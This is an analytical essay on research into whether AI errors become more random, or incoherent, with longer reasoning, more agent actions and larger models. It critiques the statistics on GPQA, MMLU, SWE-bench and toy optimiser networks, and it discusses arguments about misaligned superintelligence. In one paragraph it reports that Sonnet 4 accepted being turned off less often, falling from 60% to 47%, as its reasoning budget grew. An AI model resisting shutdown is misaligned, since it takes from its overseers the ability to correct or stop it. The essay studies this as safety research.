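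A falling share therefore suggests that the additional reasoning mainly made o3-mini's and o4-mini's answers more consistent on questions where they had varied, and did less to change wrong answers that the models gave consistently. Hägele and colleagues propose that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, which would fit this pattern. They can't check this directly because the companies don't disclose how the budgets work.

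It's also unclear how much longer a higher budget makes the reasoning. Gema and colleagues, who tested many of the same models, found that every model wrote more tokens when given a larger budget, but the correlation was modest. For the Claude models, the budget was a maximum, so raising it needn't affect an attempt that would have finished well below the old limit. If a higher budget has little effect on randomness, the reason could be that length matters little, or that the reasoning didn't get much longer.

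### Why natural and imposed length can disagree

Suppose a class takes an exam with no time limit. The students who finish last may include many who got stuck, and their mistakes may be more erratic than those of the students who finished early. If every student spent an extra half hour checking their work, the class's mistakes could still become less erratic.

The same two effects can appear together in a model. The following numbers are invented:

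| | Shorter half | Longer half |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 2,000 tokens, share 0.60 | 4,000 tokens, share 0.73 |
| High budget | 4,000 tokens, share 0.55 | 8,000 tokens, share 0.68 |

The longer half has the higher share at both budgets, and the share in each half is lower at the high budget. Attempts of 4,000 tokens have a share of 0.73 at the low budget, where they are unusually long, and 0.55 at the high budget, where they are unusually short. In this example, a user can't tell how random the errors are from the token count alone, but it helps to know whether an attempt is long for that question and budget.

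The results for o3-mini and o4-mini on GPQA follow this pattern, with a smaller effect of budget. They are hard to reconcile with the simplest causal claim, that every additional stretch of reasoning adds randomness to the error, because a higher budget should then also raise the random share of the error. The claim could still be true if higher budgets also improve how a model reasons and that improvement outweighs the randomness added by the extra length.

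Gema and colleagues found a related contrast in accuracy. As they raised Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget on Zebra Puzzles, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. When they gave models the same puzzles without mentioning a budget and ranked five samples per puzzle by length, Opus 4's longer attempts were consistently less accurate than its shorter ones. They suggest that an explicit budget may restrain aimless exploration. The contrast could also arise if, without a budget, the long attempts are the ones in which the model got stuck.

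### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened the reasoning more directly. A reasoning model writes a special marker to end its reasoning and begin its answer. Whenever a model tried to write this marker, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They did this several times on the same chain of reasoning.

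They tested three fairly small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school-level and competition mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained the models to imitate its larger R1 model. Accuracy first improved and then declined as reasoning grew longer. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school problems, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. In one example, a model asked for the profit on a renovated house correctly answered $70,000 after about 5,000 tokens but gave a loss of $10,000 after 12,000.

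To measure randomness, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each "Wait" extension, sampled several answers from that point, and computed the entropy of those answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it rose from 0.02 at about 2,700 tokens to 0.12 at about 5,000 and 3.0 at about 16,100. Entropy also rose with reasoning length in the two larger models.

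Ghosal and colleagues argue that this growing variance explains why accuracy rises and then falls. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve, centred on the best answer $\mu_r$, with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $d$ is the distance between the two means and $s$ is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

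$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2s)}}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

If the answers cluster away from the best one, a little more variance helps because some of them then land near it. With too much variance, most land far from it again. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero shows that the benefit peaks at $s=d^2$. On this account, the early gains come from the wider spread of answers, and the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

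This model assumes that $\mu_\pi$, and therefore the bias, stays fixed while the variance grows, so the variance share must rise. The experiment didn't test whether the average answer stayed the same as the reasoning grew longer, and measuring entropy can't show this because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Answers could become more scattered while their average also moved further from the truth, which might leave the variance share unchanged or even lower it.

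The entropy also covers only part of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues measure. They drew independent samples, each with its own chain of reasoning, whereas Ghosal and colleagues kept one chain and resampled what came after it. If $G$ is the answer and $V$ the chain in the formula from Graham and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues measured $H(G\mid V)$, the uncertainty that remains once the chain is written. They didn't measure $I(G;V)$, which captures disagreement between independent chains. On MATH-500, $H(G\mid V)$ was only 0.02 when the model stopped by itself, so a finished chain almost determined what followed.

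The later increase in entropy also seems too large to come only from differences in the final answer. At about 16,100 tokens on MATH-500, the entropy was 3.0, yet accuracy was still 78.3%. If the entropy counted only distinct answers to the problem, the wrong 22% would have to be spread evenly over more than a thousand different answers on average. That assumes entropy is measured in bits, and the number would be even larger with nats. The measure therefore probably includes differences in how the model words its reply. The rise still suggests that the model's output becomes more varied, but much of that variation may not affect which answer the model gives.

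Adding "Wait" lengthens the reasoning, but it also suggests that something is wrong with what the model has just written. A model that has reached the right answer is, in effect, repeatedly told to doubt it. The longest GSM-8K chains were also about 40 times as long as the model's own, far beyond the ordinary variation between attempts at the same question. Hägele and colleagues similarly note that reasoning extended in this way may not reflect what models do naturally.

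They also measured how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" without being prompted to, relative to the length of the reasoning. This frequency had no clear relation to the variance share on GPQA. On MMLU, the variance share was higher on questions where the word was more frequent, for all model sizes. These comparisons are between questions, so difficulty may again explain the association.

The "Wait" experiment shows that forcing a small model to continue long after it has finished can make it less reliable. It is weak evidence about GPQA because the cause is different, the models are small, and the experiment measured neither a variance share nor the spread across independent chains.

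### When longer reasoning produces systematic errors

Systematic error can also grow with reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict the grades of 500 students from information such as their study time, sleep and stress levels. Study time had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew, and they became less accurate.

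With longer reasoning, the predictions shifted towards the same misleading features across the whole set of students. This changed the average prediction, and therefore the bias. If longer reasoning had only added random noise to each prediction, the correlation with every feature would have moved towards zero. Worked examples in the prompt largely prevented the shift. But in the same test without worked examples, Qwen3-32B became more accurate with a higher reasoning budget.

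The average answer also changed on a safety test, the survival-instinct questions from Model-Written Evals. As Sonnet 4's reasoning budget rose, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for DeepSeek's R1. The decline in Sonnet 4's average doesn't show whether its answers also became more random, because 47% could come from a near-even split on every question or from consistently accepting on some questions and consistently refusing on the rest.

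Neither result includes a variance share, so they don't contradict the findings on GPQA. But they make it unsafe to assume that all errors in long reasoning are random. A model may use the additional tokens to justify a particular mistake, and if it justifies the same mistake each time, asking again won't expose it.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

The missing experiment would randomly assign reasoning lengths to attempts at the same question under the same prompt. It would need a model whose reasoning researchers can see and control, such as Qwen3. They could control length with length-controlled policy optimisation, a training method Ghosal and colleagues mention, which teaches a model to write reasoning of a requested length. This would be better than inserting "Wait", which introduces doubt. With enough samples at each length, the researchers could compute bias and variance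 separately and see which changes.

If longer reasoning itself makes errors more random, the variance share should rise with the assigned length. If length is only a sign that an attempt is going badly, the share should stay flat or fall, though attempts that run over their assigned length might still have more random errors. The researchers would also have to check that the model reasons the same way at every length, since a model that has learned to be brief may skip steps or guess.

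A branching test could then show whether the model is already uncertain before its reasoning gets long. The researchers would let the model reason normally, save the first 500 tokens of each chain, and have the model complete each opening 30 times. They would check whether the openings that lead to more varied answers came from longer chains. If so, the long attempts were already uncertain at 500 tokens, before most of the additional reasoning took place. If the variation in answers doesn't predict the length of the original chain, the extra randomness of the long attempts must arise later in the chain.

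## Do errors become more random as systems take more actions?

Unlike a reasoning token, which changes only the model's own text, an action changes something outside the model. An agent that edits a file, for example, must then work with the edited file. Hägele and colleagues studied such sequences in two experiments. In the first, three commercial models repaired real software, and variance made up a larger share of their errors where they took more actions. This experiment is closer to practical use, but many of its tests reject correct work. The second experiment trained small neural networks to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Variance's share of the error rose with both the number of steps and the size of the network. This setup is more controlled, although the variance appears to come from different starting points instead of repeated attempts at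 one task.

### The coding experiment

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that developers reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Two sets of unit tests then check the model's change. The target tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests already pass and should still pass after the change, which shows that it hasn't broken other features. The model doesn't see the tests, and it solves a task only if all of them pass.

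Hägele and colleagues ran o3-mini, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 30 times on every task, for 15,000 runs per model. They used a simple agent loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a command, a Linux command line executes it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. The models had no special tools for searching or editing code. Each run could last at most 250 messages and one hour.

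All 30 runs of a task start from the same instructions, so differences between prompts, which were a concern on GPQA, don't affect these results. In the coding runs, the evaluation software let Sonnet 4 reason only in its first message. Its results therefore apply to a model that reasons once and then takes many actions, and its reasoning token counts on these tasks are unusually low.

### What the variance share means for unit tests

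Take one task with $T$ tests and $R=30$ runs, and let $y_{r,j}$ be 1 if run $r$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. With $\bar y_j$ as the proportion of runs that pass test $j$, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{coverage error}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_j(1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

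Because every outcome is 0 or 1, the coverage error is the proportion of tests that fail. A test with pass rate $p$ contributes $(1-p)/T$ to the error, $(1-p)^2/T$ to the squared bias and $p(1-p)/T$ to the variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives $p$, so the variance share of a single test is its pass rate.

For a group of tasks, the variance share is the chance that a failed test, chosen at random from all the failures with every task weighted equally, would pass in another run, apart from a small correction for the limited number of runs. A share of 0.3 means that about three in ten failed tests would pass on a second attempt.

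The calculation looks only at test results. If a model fixes the same bug in thirty different ways and every version passes, there is no variance. But target tests and regression tests count equally, which can have odd effects. Consider an invented task with one target test and 19 regression tests:

| Behaviour over many runs | Runs that solve the task | Coverage error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
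| Never fixes the issue, never breaks anything | 0% | 0.050 | 0 |
| Never fixes the issue, breaks every regression test in one run out of ten | 0% | 0.145 | 0.59 |
| Fixes the issue in half the runs, never breaks anything | 50% | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Fixes the issue in nine runs out of ten, breaks everything in the tenth | 90% | 0.100 | 0.90 |

The models in the first two rows never solve the task. The second has a high share because it occasionally breaks working code, and each time it does, 19 more tests fail. The model in the last row has the highest share even though it is by far the most useful. On tasks with many regression tests, the variance may therefore depend more on how often a model breaks working code than on how reliably it fixes the issue.

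### The results by number of actions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the tasks as they had grouped the GPQA questions, but by the average number of actions a model took. The random share of the error rose with the number of actions for all three models. Sorting the tasks by total output tokens or by reasoning tokens alone gave qualitatively similar results.

The share might seem bound to rise on harder tasks, but for unit tests the arithmetic tends to push it down. Let $m$ be the mean pass rate of all the tests in a group and $v$ the variance of the pass rates between tests. Then

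$$\text{variance share}=m-\frac{v}{1-m}.$$

Coverage error rises with the number of actions, so $m$ falls, which by itself would lower the share. For the share to rise anyway, the second term must shrink by even more, which means that pass rates must be less divided between tests that a model nearly always passes and tests that it nearly always fails. On tasks with many actions, failures are therefore spread over more tests that the model could have passed, a pattern in the results that a general loss of accuracy wouldn't produce.

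On the tasks with the fewest actions, o3-mini has the lowest share of random error, but its share rises fastest as the number of actions grows. o4-mini's share starts higher and rises more slowly. Hägele and colleagues note that o3-mini performs badly overall, but solves more tasks in the groups where it takes more actions. They suggest that it does better when it engages more with a task.

That makes o3-mini's steep curve harder to interpret. Suppose the model gives up early on some tasks and leaves the issue unfixed in every run. Each target test then has a pass rate of 0 and a variance share of 0. On tasks where it keeps working, it might fix the issue in three runs out of ten, which would give those tests a variance share of 0.3. Its failures are less repeatable on these tasks because it sometimes succeeds. Part of o3-mini's increase may therefore come from greater effort, although "more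 incoherent" sounds like a loss of control. The curve's low starting point is consistent with this explanation, since a model that rarely passes a test will mostly fail it in the same way.

Tasks that take more actions may also be harder, so the team split the 30 runs of each task at the median number of actions, as they had split GPQA attempts by length. The random share of error was much higher in the half with more actions, while the proportion of solved tasks differed only slightly.

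The failures in one half could be worse than in the other even though both halves solved a similar proportion of tasks. A run that leaves the issue unfixed and a run that also breaks nineteen other features both count as unsolved. An agent has more opportunities to edit code in a longer run, and an agent that has already broken something needs more actions to repair it. If the longer half contains more damaged code, its variance would be higher with little change in the number of solved tasks. Comparing the halves on target tests and regression tests separately would show whether this happened.

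As with reasoning length, the split doesn't show that stopping an agent earlier would make its failures less random. An early wrong guess about where the bug is could cause both a long search and an unpredictable result.

### Runs that reached a limit

When a run reached 250 messages or one hour, the team scored it as if the model had changed nothing, counting the regression tests as passed and the target tests as failed. This is a reasonable way to grade unfinished work, but it mixes two different outcomes in the same average.

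Suppose a model fixes an issue every time it finishes, but a limit cuts off 12 of its 30 runs. The target test then has a pass rate of 0.6 and a variance share of 0.6. This measured randomness comes from where the researchers set the limit, and with a longer limit there might be no error at all. If the limit cuts off all 30 runs, they all fail in the same way and the variance share is 0.

The effect on the overall trend could therefore go either way. Tasks that sometimes reach the limit would raise the share among long tasks, while tasks that nearly always reach it would lower the share. The rule also hides damage from unfinished work. A model's half-finished edits might break most of the tests when time runs out, but the regression tests would still be scored as passing. This makes cut-off runs look more alike than they were.

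The median split has a related problem. When fewer than half of a task's runs reach the 250-message limit, all the runs that reach it fall in the longer half. That half then mixes finished attempts with automatic failures, while the shorter half contains only finished attempts and any that ran out of time. However, the two halves solved a similar proportion of tasks. If many long runs had failed only because of the message limit, the longer half should have solved noticeably fewer, unless its remaining runs did better than the short ones. The limit is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

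The one-hour limit is harder to judge because it can stop a run that has taken few actions, if the company's servers respond slowly or the project's commands take a long time. Hägele and colleagues don't report how many runs reached either limit. Repeating the analysis on tasks where every run finished on its own would show how much the rule matters.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The decomposition counts a failed test as an error by the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for a large part of the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those examined and about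 one-sixth of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task is to make a tool for drawing class diagrams take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the test file can't load. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One such task describes a single missing solution in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three issues. Models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

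A correct fix that fails in every run adds to the bias, just as a wrong answer key does. This consistent failure also gives such problems a large weight in the total error.

Flawed tests can even produce a rising variance share by themselves. In the following invented groups, each task has one test, and one task in ten is impossible to pass:

| | Tasks with few actions | Tasks with many actions |
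|---|---|---|
| Solved in every run | 8 | 4 |
| Solved in half the runs | 1 | 5 |
| Flawed test, failed in every run | 1 | 1 |
| Variance share | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Variance share without the flawed task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the flawed tasks, the random share of error is the same in both groups. With them, it is more than twice as high in the second group as in the first, although flawed tasks are equally common in both. The one impossible task in each group accounts for most of the error in the first group, where the model otherwise does well, but only a small part in the second, where the model often fails on other tasks too.

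Real flawed tasks may not be spread evenly across the groups. A model has no access to the tests, so it gets no sign that a correct fix will fail, and it may finish quickly. That would put many flawed tasks in the group with few actions and exaggerate the trend further. But vague descriptions may also lead to long searches. If most flawed tasks are in the group with many actions, they add repeated failures there, and the true increase is steeper than the published one. Recomputing the curves without the 82 problems would show whether the flawed tasks exaggerate or understate the increase.

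A flawed test doesn't always cause the same failure either. If a model happens to choose the name `get_annotation` in three runs out of ten, the tests in that file can pass in those runs and must fail in the others. This variance comes from the choice of name, and the quality of the fix may be the same every time.

Memorised solutions are a further difficulty. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks, so they must have seen them in training. In its reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly identified it as part of a later release of the software. These models are newer than the ones in the variance experiment, so the audit doesn't show how much o3-mini, o4-mini or Sonnet 4 had memorised. Memorisation adds nothing to either the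 bias or the variance if a model solves the task from memory in every run, but it would add to both if the model recalled a detail only sometimes.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken too. The re-analysis by Graham and colleagues doesn't help with coding, because it re-measured consistency only on MMLU and GPQA. The median split remains the stronger coding result, because both halves contain the same tests, including any flawed ones. The published trend between tasks needs to be checked on a cleaned set of problems before anyone relies on its slope.

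### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The second experiment avoids disputed tests by using a goal with an exact mathematical definition. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a network first learns which goal to aim for or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to copy an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly changes some numbers to reduce the value of a function. The trained network is a simple version of what AI-safety researchers call a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself works towards a goal.

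The function is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

where $x$ is a position with four coordinates, $b$ is the lowest point and $A$ is a matrix that sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. One can picture a long, narrow valley. The team chose a condition number of 50, which means that the function curves 50 times as strongly across the valley as along its floor. This makes the lowest point harder to reach, because the downhill direction points mostly towards the valley floor and only slightly towards the end of it.

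A hand-written optimiser supplied the examples. At each position it takes a step of fixed length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent, which in the usual form is

$$u=-0.005\,\frac{A(x-b)}{\lVert A(x-b)\rVert}.$$

The team ran it from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each. They recorded every position $x$ with the step $u$ that followed it, about 80 million pairs, and set aside a tenth of the paths to check the trained networks.

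Transformers process tokens, so the team wrote each number as a short string in scientific notation, with four digits after the decimal point and only digits and signs as tokens. For example, the coordinate 0.5 is $5.0000\times10^{-1}$ and becomes `+150000`, which consists of the sign, the size of the negative exponent, and the five digits. Each number takes seven tokens. A position and a step have four numbers each, so a pair takes 56 tokens, and the whole dataset contains about 4.5 billion tokens.

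The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Like language models, they learned by predicting the next token. During training, each prediction started from a correct position on one of the optimiser's paths.

In the test, the networks had to work from their own results. The network reads a position and writes a step, and the software converts the step back into numbers and adds it to the position. The network then reads the new position, and the cycle repeats for 2,048 steps. Its only input is the current position, so it has no record of earlier steps. The software permits only signs and digits, each in its proper place, so every output is a valid number. Networks of each size ran from 4,096 starting points.

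### Where the spread comes from

The team measured bias and variance relative to the lowest point $b$, with distances weighted by the steepness of the function. With $x_i$ as the position that the network reaches from starting point $i$, and $\bar x$ as the mean of the $N=4{,}096$ positions, the natural form of the split is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\lVert x_i-b\rVert_A^2=\lVert\bar x-b\rVert_A^2+\frac1N\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert_A^2,\qquad \lVert z\rVert_A^2=z^{\top}Az.$$

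The left side is twice the average value of $f$, so the error is exactly what the optimiser is meant to reduce.

On the benchmarks, variance comes from randomly sampled tokens and sometimes from different worked examples. The optimiser experiment has neither. Hägele and colleagues state that they used greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which the network always takes the most probable token. Each starting point therefore leads to only one path, so the variance has to come from differences between starting points.

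If each starting point counts as a task, the experiment has only one attempt per task, and a network that fails from a given point will fail the same way every time. Averaging several runs from that point would remove none of the error, whereas averaging repeated answers on GPQA removes much of the variance. "Variance share" therefore refers to a different property in each case.

Bias and variance in the optimiser experiment still relate to goals. Suppose a network starts from many places around the valley. If all its paths end at the same wrong point, the error is bias, and the network behaves like an optimiser with the wrong target. If the paths end in scattered places around the true minimum, no single wrong target explains them, and the error is variance. A network can be deterministic and still have no consistent target. The result therefore bears more on Sohl-Dickstein's original question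 about relentless pursuit of one goal than on whether a language model would give a different answer next time.

### Rising with every step

The variance share rose with the number of steps for networks of every size, but in the smaller ones it then levelled off at a lower value. These networks eventually could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. The larger networks followed the path for longer, and in the team's example, the largest ones match it almost perfectly at the end.

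The plateau illustrates that a low variance share is weak evidence about a system's purpose. A small network that gets stuck may stop in roughly the same place from many starting points, so its mean position is wrong and its paths differ little. A competent optimiser with the wrong target would produce the same pattern, but the small network produces it because it isn't good enough at predicting the next step.

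The starting points affect how much of the rise reflects imperfect networks, but the paper describes them only in general terms. If they surrounded the lowest point evenly, their mean would already be there, so the bias would be close to 0 before the first step. The share, as defined above, would then start near 1 and could barely rise. It could rise if the points lay more to one side, or if the team calculated the two terms differently.

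Variance's share of the error can rise even for a flawless optimiser if the starting points are all to one side of the minimum. In a one-dimensional example, the minimum is at 0 and two paths start at 1 and 3. Their mean is 2, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1 and the share is 0.2. Both paths move the same distance per step. When each has moved by 1, they are at 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. The squared bias has fallen to 1 and the variance is still 1, so the share has risen to 0.5, although neither path contains a mistake.

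The fixed step length also leaves some scatter at the end of a perfect path. An optimiser that is 0.002 to the right of the minimum takes a step of 0.005 and lands 0.003 to the left, then steps back again, and never settles. From many starting points, the final positions would lie on both sides of the minimum, with a mean close to it, so nearly all of this small error would be variance. A network that copies the optimiser perfectly also reproduces this scatter.

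These effects may be small compared with the networks' own mistakes. One could check this by computing the same share for the hand-written optimiser from the same 4,096 starting points. Only the difference between each network's curve and that baseline would come from faulty imitation.

### Bias falls faster than variance as networks grow

The networks' prediction loss on their training task fell with size according to a power law, so each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor, the loss shrank by a roughly constant factor. When Hägele and colleagues had the networks build each step on their own previous ones, both bias and variance shrank with size, but bias shrank much faster.

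The consequence is easiest to see if both parts follow power laws. With $N$ now standing for the number of parameters, let $\text{bias}^2=aN^{-\alpha}$ and $\text{variance}=cN^{-\beta}$. Then

$$\text{variance share}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{a}{c}N^{-(\alpha-\beta)}}.$$

Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, variance's share of the error approaches 1 as networks grow, however small the total error becomes. As an invented example, let $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, and let a small network have an error of 1.0, half from squared bias and half from variance. A network 100 times as large, about the range of sizes in the experiment, would have a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.05. Variance's share would rise to 0.91, while the total error would drop to 0.055.

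The average final position approaches the minimum faster than the individual final positions gather around their average. The team concludes that networks learn the correct objective before they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably, but the measurements don't establish this. Knowing the objective can improve the average, but so can errors in opposite directions that cancel. A small network can also have a high bias because it gets stuck, even if it hasn't learned a wrong objective.

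### Extrapolating from toy systems

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* builds on the second of these points. It distinguishes bias that comes from a lack of ability from bias that comes from what a system is inclined to do. Worries about misaligned superintelligence concern a system that could do what its makers want but pursues something else. The small networks have high bias because they can't yet follow the optimiser. The critique therefore concludes that the disappearance of this bias as they grow gives practically no evidence about a superintelligent system.

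Sohl-Dickstein replied that current AI owes its progress to this kind of extrapolation. Researchers measured how the loss of small models fell with size, found regular laws, and used them to predict the loss of much larger models. He expects measurements of how the parts of the error relate to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. He also questioned the critic's distinction, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

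Another commenter defended the experiment more modestly. If advanced systems tended to become skilled optimisers before acquiring the right target, their failures should be consistent, with high bias. In the experiment bias falls first, which the commenter considered some evidence for the opposite order, but very weak evidence about much more capable systems.

The success of scaling laws gives only limited support to Sohl-Dickstein's argument. Those laws usually predict one quantity, the loss, for larger models of the same kind trained on similar data. Drawing a conclusion about superintelligence from the optimiser experiment requires extending the trend from 5 million parameters to vastly larger systems, and also assuming that it holds for a different kind of task, training method and source of variance. A scaling law that is very regular in one setting can have different exponents, or reverse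 direction, in another.

The choice of task matters most for the question of goals. Every example in the training data comes from an optimiser that descends the same function on which the networks are tested, so nothing in the data rewards a different target. In the cases that worry the critic, training leaves room for several goals, or rewards the wrong one, and a capable system might learn a wrong goal very well. Hägele and colleagues accept part of this objection. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. More capable models may close the first gap, but that doesn't close the second. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate the error where the objective is badly specified. The optimiser experiment sets the second gap to zero by design, so the fall in bias it found isn't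 evidence about that gap.

The experiment is more useful as a demonstration that a network trained only to predict the next token can get its average result right well before its individual results are reliable. Researchers have to measure larger systems directly to learn whether they follow the same order. The pattern is already less uniform in existing language models than in the toy networks, since the variance share falls with model size on easy questions.

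## Do larger models become more consistent on easy tasks but not on hard ones?

Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same questions. On easy questions, random error made up a smaller share of total error in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed about the same or rose with model size, even though the larger models were more accurate there too. Hägele and colleagues call this rise noisy, and the way they chose the hardest questions could have produced part of it.

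### The Qwen3 experiment on MMLU

The models were from the Qwen3 family, had up to 32 billion parameters, and ran with reasoning switched on. Each answered the same 5,700 MMLU questions at least 30 times. The team sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them and split them into equal groups. With five groups, each has about 1,140 questions.

In the earlier GPQA comparison, the team grouped questions separately for each model, by that model's own reasoning length. On MMLU, they grouped questions by the largest model's reasoning length, so all models face the same questions within each group. A property of the questions alone therefore can't explain why two models differ within a group. This answers the objection in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* that such a property could explain the link between length and random error.

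Reasoning length worked fairly well as a measure of difficulty. Questions that required longer reasoning from the largest model tended to require longer reasoning from the smaller ones too, and accuracy fell from the group of questions with the shortest reasoning to the group with the longest.

Accuracy improved with model size in every group, and fastest in the hardest one. The variance share fell with size on the easy questions. For the hardest questions, Hägele and colleagues' descriptions vary. They write in one place that the share "remains constant or increases", and in another that the models become more incoherent with scale. The first, more cautious wording fits the trend better, since they call it noisy.

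### Two parts of the error, shrinking at different rates

Within each group, the team fitted separate power laws to squared bias (exponent $\alpha$) and variance (exponent $\beta$), as in the earlier formula for the optimiser networks. The variance share of the error rises with model size if variance shrinks more slowly than squared bias ($\beta < \alpha$), and falls if variance shrinks faster.

Hägele and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was similar in all the groups, while $\beta$ dropped sharply from the easy groups to the hard ones. In the hardest group $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$. They show the fitted slopes in charts and describe only their order in the text, so the following numbers are invented. They use $\alpha=0.5$ in both groups, with $\beta=0.75$ for the easy questions and $\beta=0.25$ for the hard ones:

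| | Smaller model | Model 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group: bias² | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Easy group: variance | 0.100 | 0.0125 |
| Easy group: variance share | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hard group: bias² | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Hard group: variance | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Hard group: variance share | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The larger model has lower bias² and variance on both the easy and the hard questions. On the hard questions, its variance is half the smaller model's and its bias² is a quarter, so it is "more incoherent" only in the sense that variance makes up a larger share of its error.

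The table also shows how accuracy can improve fastest on the hardest questions while variance there shrinks slowest. Total error drops more in the hard group (by 0.625, against about 0.16 in the easy group) because there was much more of it to remove, but it drops by a larger proportion in the easy group. Accuracy in percentage points reflects the absolute drop, and the exponents reflect the proportional drop.

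Variance might shrink slowly on hard questions because models start out mostly wrong on them. As models go from mostly wrong to mostly right on a question, variance first rises and then falls, as in the earlier example of three models with one, five and nine correct answers out of ten. If even the 32-billion-parameter model is only partway through this change on the hardest questions, we should expect little reduction in variance there, though a still larger model might well show one.

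### Why the share falls on easy questions

In that example, though, the variance share rises at every stage, so it doesn't explain why the share would fall in the easy groups, where the models are already good.

An increasing share of the remaining errors must be ones that the model repeats. These could be gaps in knowledge or mistakes in the answer key. In an invented group of 100 easy questions, two have the wrong answer marked as correct, and every model "misses" both each time. A small model also splits its answers evenly between the right letter and one wrong letter on ten other questions. Its Brier error is $10\times1+2\times2=14$, of which 5 is variance, a share of 0.36. A large model splits its answers in this way on only two questions. Its error is 6, of which 1 is variance, a share of 0.17.

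The large model in this example is more consistent, since it changes its answers on two questions instead of ten. But the share falls only because of the two bad questions, and without them it is 0.50 for both models. The effect is strongest in the easiest group because the models make so few real errors there. Recomputing the easy groups without the questions that every large model answers unanimously "wrong" would give a rough idea of the effect's size, although it would also remove some real shared misconceptions.

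### How noisy is the trend on hard questions?

With 1,140 questions and 30 answers to each, a group yields more than 34,000 answers per model, so random sampling of answers probably isn't the main source of noise. The small number of models is a more serious limitation. Each family comes in a handful of sizes, so one model that is unusually consistent or erratic for its size can change the slope of the line.

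Gemma 3, which the team later tested in the same way, comes in four sizes, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. If its share in some group rose from 0.60 to 0.65 between the smallest and largest models, the two exponents would differ by about 0.065. If the smallest model's variance were a fifth higher and everything else stayed the same, refitting the line would reduce that difference to about 0.01. A single slightly unusual model could therefore create or erase a rise of this size.

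*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, dismisses the rising Qwen3 lines on both MMLU and GPQA as noise. He may be right, but judging by eye doesn't settle it. Resampling the questions would show how much each point could vary, and leaving out one model at a time would show whether the rise depends on any single model size.

### GPQA, Gemma 3 and Llama 3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 analysis on GPQA, again grouping questions by the largest model's reasoning length, and found the same pattern. As models got larger, bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the questions with the longest reasoning, and its share of the error on those questions rose. GPQA is far smaller than MMLU, so each group contains fewer questions and a few unusual ones can affect the results more.

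The team also tested two other families whose weights are public, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Neither is a reasoning model. They have no separate stretch of reasoning before the answer, and they work through a problem only when the prompt asks them to. The results in the hardest group were:

| | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Share tends to rise with size | Share tends to rise with size |
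| Gemma 3 | Share tends to rise with size | Share tends to rise with size |
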